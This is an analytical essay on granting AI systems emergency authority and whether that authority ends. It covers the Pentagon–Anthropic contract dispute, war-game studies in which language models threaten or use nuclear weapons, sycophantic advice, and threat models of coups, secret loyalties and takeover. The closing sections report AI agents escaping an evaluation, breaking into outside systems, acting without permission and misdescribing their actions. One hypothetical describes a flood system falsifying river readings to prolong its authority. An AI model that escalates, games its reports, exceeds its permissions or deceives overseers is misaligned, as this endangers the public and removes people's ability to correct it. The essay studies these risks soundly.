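In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that wasn't in a statute.

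Hegseth's argument for setting precautions aside resembled an emergency declaration without an end date. A flood emergency ends when the water goes down, but he described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future".

Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, said it would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, but objected that current models aren't reliable enough for them. He argued that some surveillance uses are legal only because the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

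According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The company had until Friday 27 February to give way, Kahn (2026) reported in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its existence*, but it refused.

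At the end of that week, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI says it also opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department may therefore have accepted similar limits from a different company, but the deployment is classified, so outsiders can't check what the limits are or whether they work. The United States attacked Iran that same weekend, and Anthropic later stated in court that the military had used the tools it was banning.

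The department argues that a supplier that builds refusals into a model might stop the military from doing something the contract allows. Two of three judges on a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. They didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

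In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had ruled the opposite way in a case about a parallel designation under a different statute. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her ruling still stands, but the Washington ruling allows the department to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, given its record in three earlier cases.

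The administration has meanwhile extended its demand to other suppliers. In June, Trump directed national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with AI companies that repeatedly act against his policy. The policy requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable a system or prevent its use, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

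None of this shows that Claude has made a binding military decision. The dispute matters here because "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit, and there is little law on autonomous weapons. Defense One (2026) interprets the phrase to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to the military's use of force in general. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the department can rewrite it. Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days to produce an update. If suppliers can't refuse, the department could change its own policy to let a system select targets.

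The department still has a serious argument about who should set such limits. Nobody elected Anthropic, which could tighten its terms or change how its model behaves for commercial reasons. A commander would be right to worry about software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. Ryan accepts that these safeguards are weak when they rest on company contracts, which can change overnight, and wants legislators to set up independent reviewers with security clearance. That would be better than either side's arrangement, but until it exists, removing a supplier's limits removes a check without replacing it.

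### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that itself favoured strong action would add to the pressure from politicians. Studies from 2024 reported early signs of this. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now obsolete, but two studies from 2026 used much newer ones.

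In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, across several kinds of crisis. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached at least the given level of escalation.

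| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

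Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This may be the most worrying result for emergency planners, since a model that looked cautious in unhurried tests could behave very differently when time was short. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details, such as the statement in some scenarios that the model's opportunity might not come again.

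*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

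The share of recommendations that were nuclear ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a model from another Chinese company. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58%.

These figures look far milder than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model that chose a nuclear threat or strike 10% of the time would do so at least once in 79% of 15-turn games if its choices were independent. Even if the first answer is moderate, an official who consults a model every hour through a long crisis will probably get an extreme recommendation at some point. If the model's output were binding, that one answer could escalate the crisis.

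The answers were also unstable. The researchers ran each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five runs produced the same recommendation in only 43% of the escalation cases. Park's models rarely changed their recommendations, but they were choosing between two options in business scenarios. If an official based an order on a model as variable as Jensen and colleagues', the decision would depend partly on which run the official happened to read.

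Critics can fairly object that none of this predicts how a model would advise a real leader. Payne's models were trying to win a fictional contest between rival superpowers, with no real lives at stake. They may have imitated the strategists and thrillers in their training data. The same models might be more careful when advising someone who could act on their answers. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format is closer to advice, but they say it isn't meant to reproduce how people use these systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

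The objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's percentages as forecasts, but it doesn't make the models safe to rely on, because nobody has shown that they behave better in real crises. Together, the two studies give only weak evidence that language models generally recommend strong action. They give better evidence that a model's readiness to escalate can depend on details an official wouldn't expect to matter.

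### Advice that agrees with its user

One such detail may be the answer the official seems to want. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem still reached the public.

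Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that leading questions influence some models but not others. They added sentences to some versions of their escalation scenarios, stating that the country's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then made nuclear recommendations more often. The added sentences also changed the described danger, so the increase was not necessarily due to sycophancy.

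A model that tends to agree with its users would make the mayor's incentives worse. She already prefers to evacuate on a 2% chance of a flood. If she asks whether she should evacuate "to be safe" and the model recommends it, she has a written recommendation that makes waiting even riskier for her career. Her deputy may then treat the recommendation as independent confirmation, without knowing how she phrased the question.

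Before buying a system, emergency services could cheaply test whether its recommendation changes with the mayor's preference. They would give it the same river data several times, with the mayor sometimes saying that she wants to evacuate and sometimes that she would rather wait.

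## Whether the authority is given back afterwards

Suppose the invented town's flood system has lowered barriers and fined drivers for three nights, and the river has fallen. The council can end the system's authority, so that the mayor signs each order again. It can also keep the authority for the next flood, or use the system for a new purpose, such as closing the same roads during a protest. Even if the council repeals the ordinance, officials may still depend on the system. The mayor may approve whatever it recommends because the wardens who used to watch the river have taken other jobs.

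The public record will show if the system's authority has been repealed, but someone has to observe the mayor's office to learn whether she has gone back to ringing the duty engineer. A council that keeps the system isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the system may have forecast the flood better than anyone else did.

### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known theory of what happens to emergency powers comes from the economist Robert Higgs. In *The Ratchet effect*, he writes that a government's size, scope and power grow abruptly in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to the level they would have reached without the crisis. He says this is partly because laws and political arrangements change slowly, and partly because people who run or benefit from the new agencies defend them. Perhaps most importantly, the public gets used to the new powers while the government justifies them, which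 makes a larger expansion easier in the next crisis.

Other economists often tested this theory on government spending and found no lasting rise after some crises. Higgs replied, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that powers and attitudes can persist without raising spending. He cites a biographer's account of Americans who worked for the government in the Second World War and returned to their law offices with contacts and beliefs that shaped foreign policy for decades. His reply is reasonable, and it applies to software too, because a town can give its flood system more authority without spending anything. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any later policy could be attributed to wartime attitudes.

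Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the ratchet theory doesn't explain why powers can rise but not fall. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore trends in the other direction, such as the growth of individual rights. Courts may also reduce emergency powers. Lawson writes in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times* that American courts have largely deferred to the government during a crisis and asserted themselves once the immediate danger has passed. The Israeli ruling on phone tracking roughly fits that pattern.

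Powers that outlast an emergency may also be worth having. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, point out that the United States owes the emancipation of slaves to the Civil War and social security to the Great Depression. They accept the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's distinction between gaining new information about a policy from an emergency and having the political constraints on adopting it loosened. The town would be using new information if it kept its flood system because the forecasts proved accurate, whereas keeping it because no councillor dares to propose removing it would reflect only a change in the politics.

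Much of this dispute is about what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose software made 10% of a town's evacuation decisions before a flood, 80% during it and 40% three years later. If the share in similar towns that had no flood rose from 10% to 35% over the same years, the flood's ratchet effect is only 5 percentage points, not the 30 that a before-and-after comparison suggests. Such comparisons will probably exaggerate the effect of emergencies, because automation also spreads without them, as it did in the Dutch offices that automated student grants and traffic fines.

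### What became of 89 American emergencies

The United States has decades of experience with emergency powers that expire unless renewed. Becky Little recounts for History.com that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, explains that a declaration under the Act lapses after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. These declarations concern legal powers, not AI, but they show how officials treat powers that expire by default.

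The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 declarations from November 1979 to July 2025. The table shows how many had each status as of June 2026.

| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A president has renewed it and it remains in force | 44 |
| A president revoked it | 32 |
| It lapsed because no president renewed it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
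| The list records neither a renewal nor an ending | 7 |

The deadline had even less effect than the five lapsed emergencies suggest. One protected Russian assets from a uranium deal, and it lapsed in 2013 only after President Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same assets. Another, from 1980, concerned Iran, but a separate emergency over Iran from 1979 is now in its 47th year.

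If presidents renewed every surviving emergency on each anniversary, they have done so about 800 times. An emergency that reached its deadline was therefore renewed for another year about 99% of the time.

The deadline had some effect because it prompted presidents to review existing emergencies. Ten of the 32 revocations came in the week before an anniversary, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. In two of those ten, the president replaced the old emergency with a new one. But even if the deadline caused all ten revocations and the five lapses, it ended an emergency at only about one in fifty anniversaries.

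In 2019 the Brennan Center calculated that the emergencies that had ended lasted 9.6 years on average. That figure leaves out those still in force, which include the longest. It is fairer to count all 56 emergencies that presidents declared more than ten years ago, of which 34 (61%) lasted at least ten years.

Most of these declarations impose sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and disputes with other countries have no clear end date. The few that responded to disasters or epidemics were much shorter. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush suspended federal wage rules in the disaster area for eight weeks. The swine flu emergency of 2009 lapsed after a year, and the Covid emergency lasted three years. However, the emergency declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force. The Brennan Center notes that in 2017 President Trump used it to address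 a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots, a problem that had little to do with the declaration's original purpose.

An AI system's emergency authority is more likely to end if the law ties it to an event with a visible end. A flood system, for example, could lose its authority when the river falls below four metres. A system that defends networks against intruders has no equivalent threshold. The emergency that President Obama declared over malicious cyber activity in April 2015 is now in its twelfth year.

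Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto, which was a stronger check than the deadline. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Since then the president has been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can uphold the veto. Congress has ended only one emergency, the Covid emergency, in April 2023.

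A president can renew a national emergency with a single notice. In January 2026 President Trump extended his energy emergency for another year without adding any explanation, according to Diamond. Federal agencies have relied on the declaration to keep coal plants from closing and to shorten environmental reviews.

Courts have stopped some of the boldest uses of emergency powers. The Supreme Court struck down President Biden's attempt to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans under the Covid emergency, and in February 2026 it struck down Trump's global tariffs. In both cases, the Court held that the president had gone beyond what a statute allowed. It did not overturn the emergency declarations themselves, and Diamond notes that nearly a hundred statutory powers require only a declaration.

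### Emergencies that end only on paper

Counting declarations can also miss powers that outlive them, because the count treats an emergency as over once its declaration expires. Johnson describes in *Permanent Emergency* how France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015. It was supposed to last 12 days, but parliament kept renewing it for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, parliament wrote several of its powers into permanent law, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship.

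Israel has renewed its state of emergency regularly since 1948. Johnson explains that one reason is that other legal directives are valid only while an emergency exists. A town could face the same problem with its flood system. If the school board closes schools and the bus company changes its routes whenever the system shows red, the council can't withdraw the system's authority unless those bodies write new rules.

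According to Johnson, Germany's constitution does more to plan for the end of an emergency. It provides for four kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements, and the legislature must approve any of them and can end it. Johnson concludes that constitutions contain far more about how emergencies start than about how they end. The three countries were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how common these problems are. The French case does show that a deadline can encourage lawmakers to make a temporary power permanent, although the French parliament had to vote on it in public.

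Lower-level instructions can outlive a law too, as they did in the Indian offices that went on treating the Aarogya Setu app as mandatory.

### How the other systems ended

The table shows what became of the main systems in the earlier cases.

| System | Outcome | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aarogya Setu app, India | Ended | The ministry softened the rule after 16 days, and the government later switched off contact tracing |
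| Coloured zones, Italy | Ended | The zones lasted until the state of emergency did, in March 2022 |
| Emergency brake, Germany | Ended | The statute expired on its set date in June 2021 |
| Phone tracking, Israel | Ended | Judges restricted it and parliament discontinued it, though the government later planned to revive it |
| Health codes, China | New purpose, then mostly ended | Officials in Henan used them against bank depositors, and the national government dropped most checks in December 2022 |
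| NHS app alerts, England | Narrowed | The government exempted many contacts in August 2021 |
| Flood aid trigger, Bangladesh | Ended | Its authority ran out once it had released the agreed sum |
| VioGén, Spain | Kept | The interior ministry issued a new protocol in 2025 |
| TCAS | Kept | Regulators kept the rule, but each instruction ends within a minute or so |
| Patriot | Kept | A Pentagon task force asked for more operator control in 2005 |
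| Maven, United States | Kept and expanded | The number of users has roughly quadrupled since May 2025 |

Every government in the table that used software to confine people in the pandemic had stopped or narrowed the practice by the end of 2022. The systems that remain deal with dangers that don't go away, such as domestic violence, mid-air collisions and war. These outcomes don't fit the most pessimistic predictions. Mamulashvili argues in an opinion piece for Harvard's Carr Center that temporary digital measures almost never disappear once an emergency fades, and Higgs and a co-author doubted in the magazine *Reason* that governments would drop their pandemic measures.

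Higgs and Mamulashvili could fairly reply that the habits remain. Mamulashvili is mainly concerned that people now accept large-scale data collection as a form of care, and switching off an app doesn't reverse that. The Israeli government's plan to bring back phone tracking partly supports this.

The table is weak evidence about emergency systems in general. Six of the seven systems that ended or narrowed were used in the same pandemic, and they became unnecessary for the same reason. The public also learned about the cases because somebody sued, investigated or complained, and that pressure may have helped end the systems.

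Press coverage can also exaggerate how often AI systems keep their emergency authority. Suppose governments give 100 systems binding authority in a crisis, then later keep 20 and switch off 80 without an announcement. If journalists report on half of the systems that were kept and a tenth of those that were switched off, readers will hear about ten systems still in use and eight shutdowns. It will seem that more than half of the systems were kept, when only a fifth were.

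The bias can run in the opposite direction for systems that few outsiders know about. If an administrator forgets to restore the approval requirement in a hospital's security software, the lapse will probably go unreported.

Researchers could avoid both biases by listing systems when they gain authority and checking each one later. The American list of emergencies is useful because a president has to publish each declaration in the Federal Register, so the list includes unremarkable emergencies as well as notorious ones. A public register of every system whose output binds people, with the dates it gained and lost that authority, would do the same for AI.

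### Why people may be unable to take over again

Posner and Vermeule asked what mechanism would let powers rise but stop them from falling. Automation may provide one, because an organisation that relies on an automated system often gets rid of whatever it would need to work without that system.

Suppose the town would be 40,000 a year better off overall with wardens and a mayor who decides than with automatic barriers. If the council still employs the wardens, it should switch back. If it has dismissed them, and recruiting and training replacements costs 300,000, switching back would take seven and a half years to pay for itself. A council that looks five years ahead would then keep the barriers, although it wouldn't choose them if it were starting again.

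Every decision the town made may have been reasonable. The council may have dismissed the wardens because they had nothing to do, and it may have been right about the budget that year.

If the army lost the Maven software during a war, a targeting cell of 20 people couldn't do work that once took more than 2,000, and the army couldn't train the missing staff in a week. It would have to attack far fewer targets or check them less carefully.

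People also lose skills they don't practise. Letting an Airbus autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre may well be safer than relying on surprised pilots, but it gives them even less practice for when the autopilot can't fly it. An official who has spent five years approving flood forecasts could similarly forget, or never learn, how to read a river gauge.

Israel's experience with phone tracking shows the value of keeping the older method in use. The health ministry had many more interviewers by March 2021, so the judges could restrict the tracking and the country could still trace infections. The ruling would have been much riskier if the ministry had dismissed its interviewers because phone tracking was faster.

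The Pentagon's recent dispute with Anthropic suggests that dependence on an AI system can also delay a ban on it. Anthropic says in a lawsuit that the military used Claude against Iran while the government was banning the system, so the president's order apparently didn't end its use at once. This is one party's account, and a military could reasonably want more than a day or two to replace any supplier.

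Authority is also harder to take back when other people rely on the system. If a ministry abolished Spain's VioGén ratings, it would have to consider the judges who consult them as well as the police. Mamulashvili adds that new data tools become part of budgets, routines and performance targets, and that officials then defend them as efficient rather than necessary. She offers no measurements, but this change of argument is worth watching for. If a council adopted automatic barriers because people might drown but keeps them because they save on overtime, it should debate the second reason openly.

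Software is in some ways easier to remove than a government agency. Unlike the agency's staff, it has no career to protect, and an administrator can often withdraw its permissions by changing one setting. Whether people take the authority back therefore depends largely on whether someone can still do the work once the software is removed.

### Expiry dates that do something

The American record suggests that an expiry date achieves little when the official who holds the power can renew it with a notice. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on emergencies declared by a president. Congress would then have to pass an ordinary law to keep the power in force. The limit might also lead to more laws like the French one, and it could cut off a useful power in the middle of a disaster.

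A law can also stay in force past its expiry date without parliament choosing to extend it, as Israel's phone tracking law did when an election automatically prolonged it. A law that makes an AI system's output binding should rule out such automatic extensions.

A second expiry date could apply to the software itself. The flood system needs a digital credential to lower the barriers, and an engineer could issue one that stops working on 1 June unless two named officials renew it. The system would then lose access even if nobody noticed that the law had changed. In 2018 one of the American emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late. A legal lapse like that doesn't disconnect any equipment.

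The credential could expire during a flood. The engineers can reduce this risk by choosing an expiry date outside the flood season and by making the system fall back to giving advice when the credential expires. It would still forecast the river and recommend closing the road, but a person would have to lower the barrier, so the town would need someone who knows how.

For this reason the town should practise running a flood response by hand. Twice a year the staff could spend an evening reading the gauges, ringing the duty engineer and moving the barriers with a key. If these drills cost 20,000 a year and kept enough part-time wardens trained to cut the cost of switching back from 300,000 to 50,000, the switch would pay for itself in 15 months instead of seven and a half years. Even if the town never withdrew the system's authority, the drills would help if the software failed during a flood.

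Drills are easy to do badly. If the staff know the date in advance and bring in retired wardens for the evening, the drill will show that the town could have coped ten years ago rather than whether it could cope now. An unannounced drill with the people actually on duty is more informative, though staff will find it more annoying.

The last remedy is to make whoever wants to renew the authority prove that the town still needs it. At present, an opponent often has to prove that a system does harm, usually without access to its records. A council could set measurable criteria at the start, which Israel's judges found missing. For example, renewal could require that the system gave fewer false alarms than the duty engineer, and that the town couldn't get the same protection by hiring two more wardens.

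The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually will be. If the system closed a road 12 times last year and nobody drowned, its supporters can say it saved lives and its critics can say the road was safe. Nobody can tell from the closures who is right, because nobody knows what drivers would have done if the road had stayed open. The system therefore keeps its authority if the rule is that someone must disprove its value, but goes back to advising if its supporters must prove it.

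Letting the system's authority lapse could lead to deaths if the system was working, so the council needs better evidence before the vote. It could get some from the evening drills. Staff could work from data on past floods whose outcome the town already knows, and record their own decisions before seeing the system's. After a few years the council would have a fair comparison between the staff and the software, and would know whether the staff were still good enough to take over.

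## Could emergency authority for AI end in catastrophe?

A town that leaves its flood barriers under automatic control for too long wastes some money and lets its staff get out of practice. A catastrophe would be far worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the word for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. None of the emergency systems described so far has come close to causing that. The argument that a future one might has five premises:

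1. Governments will rely on capable AI systems in crises.
2. Some crisis will give such a system binding authority over something vital, such as weapons, the power grid or people's freedom to move.
3. The authority will outlast the crisis.
4. The system, or whoever controls it, will use the authority against people's interests.
5. By then, people will be unable to take it back.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, though several authors defend parts of it, mostly by reasoning about hypothetical cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction.

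A chain of premises like this one is easy to misjudge. Suppose the five premises have probabilities of 90%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then about one in 740. These numbers are invented, and the last number may be too low, because a ruler who means to misuse a system will first try to make sure that nobody can take it away. If the last number were 50%, the overall probability would be about one in 150.

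Governments have already given software binding authority in emergencies, and have sometimes left that authority in place afterwards. The harder questions are how capable the systems will be, what could cause their authority to be used against people, and whether people could still revoke it.

### Will governments rely on capable AI?

The US military has already used Maven, which includes language models, in its war with Iran. But the argument that emergency authority for AI could end in catastrophe depends on systems that can plan and act across many kinds of work, and most AI in civil emergencies still only supplies information.

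Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances, which are the tools and resources it could use, from its permissions, which are what people authorise it to do with them. A flood system connected to the barriers has the affordance to lower them but may lack permission. They expect governments and companies to widen both over time, because each extension could bring savings or an advantage over a rival.

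Several crises at once would add to the pressure to let AI make decisions. Bales argues that harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, could interact and leave a society less able to deal with any of them. Suppose a town has 30 trained emergency staff, and a flood and a cyberattack on the power supply would each need 20. If both happen together, the town is ten people short, and letting software make some of the decisions is an obvious way to fill the gap. This example extends Bales's argument, which doesn't rest on emergency powers.

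In a sudden crisis, a mayor has no time to install a new planning system, so she will mostly use what the town already has. Wars and epidemics last long enough for a government to buy something new, and they give it a reason to rush testing. India, for example, launched its contact-tracing app within weeks. The first premise is therefore probably true of wealthy governments in long crises, but less certain in sudden ones such as flash floods.

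### A mistaken system acting at scale

A system can cause a disaster without anyone intending harm. Stix and colleagues describe "pure malfunctions", in which a system stops working properly for an unforeseen reason. In their harmless example, older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to. The string was so rare that the models never used it, and nobody knew about the fault until users came across it.

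Such a fault becomes dangerous in what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, where a system has enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They speculate that most paths from there eventually end badly, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. They treat emergencies mainly as events that need response plans, so applying their reasoning to emergency authority is also an extension of it.

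Stix and colleagues are right that a government can't prove an AI system with emergency authority safe in advance, but it doesn't follow that the system will eventually fail catastrophically. If the chance of a disastrous fault is 1% every year, there is a 63% chance of one within a century. But if engineers halve the risk each year, the total probability never exceeds 2%, however long the system runs. Most malfunctions are also more like the odd string than a disaster.

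A mistake would become a catastrophe only if it affected many places at once and did irreparable damage before anyone could intervene. Bales points out that AI could make fewer errors than the people or systems it replaces and still cause larger accidents. Suppose local control rooms have 100 small failures a year, each doing 1 unit of damage, and a national AI system fails once a decade, doing 500 units. The national system halves the average yearly damage, from 100 units to 50, but people have to survive a single failure that does five times as much damage as the local failures did in a year.

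Even so, a country can recover from most failures of that kind. The clearest exception is a failure involving nuclear weapons, which language models have threatened to use, or used, in simulated crises. Stix and colleagues would rule out giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

A system can also work as its designers intended and still do lasting harm if they gave it the wrong target. Bales notes that AI may perform best when it pursues something easy to measure, such as economic output, which is an imperfect stand-in for human wellbeing. Emergencies encourage this kind of simplification. A government might reasonably tell a system to minimise infections during the worst month of an epidemic. If the government then forgot to change the target, the system would keep recommending that people stay at home, because reopening schools could only increase infections.

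Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how a large number of such systems could together leave people with little influence. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The paper compares such states with oil-rich ones, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

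This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on ordinary incentives, such as competition between companies and between countries. An emergency would at most speed up the process. Their comparison with oil states makes the early stages plausible. They offer much less support for their claim that the process could end in extinction, and a state that neglects its citizens may still keep them alive.

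### A small group ruling through a system

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explicitly includes emergencies in its account of how one person or a few people could seize a country. Forethought shares O'Keefe's worry that a ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems wouldn't need anyone's consent.

If an illegal order needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000, compared with 95% if the order needs only five people. This calculation exaggerates the protection that large numbers give, because people copy each other and a single refusal rarely stops a coup. But it helps explain why five officials were enough to misuse the health codes in Henan.

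The AI might openly obey the ruler. For example, an army might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict. An insider at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's machines. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army.

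According to Forethought, a war, pandemic or natural disaster could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. A head of state might also manufacture the emergency. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a head of state uses AI to launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. People blame a foreign power, and the attack serves as the justification for emergency powers.

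Most of these scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons development. In April 2025 Forethought said this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. Cyber offence has advanced quickly since then. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws and work out attacks on protected systems without human guidance at each step. These abilities don't show that the model could run a government, and no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

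Forethought recommends that AI companies write limits into their government contracts, partly because a government can't change those terms by itself. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can punish a supplier that refuses and turn to another. Contract terms are therefore a weak check unless the main suppliers all insist on similar terms or the law requires them.

### A system pursuing aims of its own

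A system might also pursue an outcome that nobody chose, a problem researchers call misalignment. Its developers may have specified its goal badly, or training may have produced a different goal from the one they intended. To cause a catastrophe, such a system would have to plan over a long period, gain access to something vital, and hide its actions until people could no longer stop it.

Bales gives several reasons to doubt the traditional arguments for an AI takeover. They assume a system that is inclined to seek power even at great risk and capable enough to succeed. People may avoid building such a system, and they would have their own AI tools to help resist it. But he argues that a takeover becomes more plausible in a society that several crises have already weakened. If powerful people have already given a system much of what it would need, it needs less ability to take the rest. Emergency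 authority could have the same effect, for example by giving a system control of a country's checkpoints that it would otherwise have to break into.

A misaligned system might also exaggerate or prolong the emergency. Nothing in the design of an ordinary flood-forecasting program would encourage this. But suppose developers train a more capable system by rewarding it for every night on which nobody drowns. Closing flooded roads prevents drownings, so the training could favour forecasts that keep roads closed. If the system's authority ended when the river fell below four metres, it might learn to report 4.1 metres when the true level was 3.9. This could happen even if the system had no general drive for power. A warden measuring the river by hand would catch the false report, but the town might no longer employ one.

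There seems to be no documented case of an AI system prolonging a real emergency in this way. However, Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions. A crisis would give such systems many opportunities to ask, though experiments have produced mixed results on whether danger makes people more trusting.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Capable AI systems sometimes exceed what people have authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents were trying to complete their assignment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Engadget's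 *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at Australia's public health insurance system.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. During internal tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its own actions inaccurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits.

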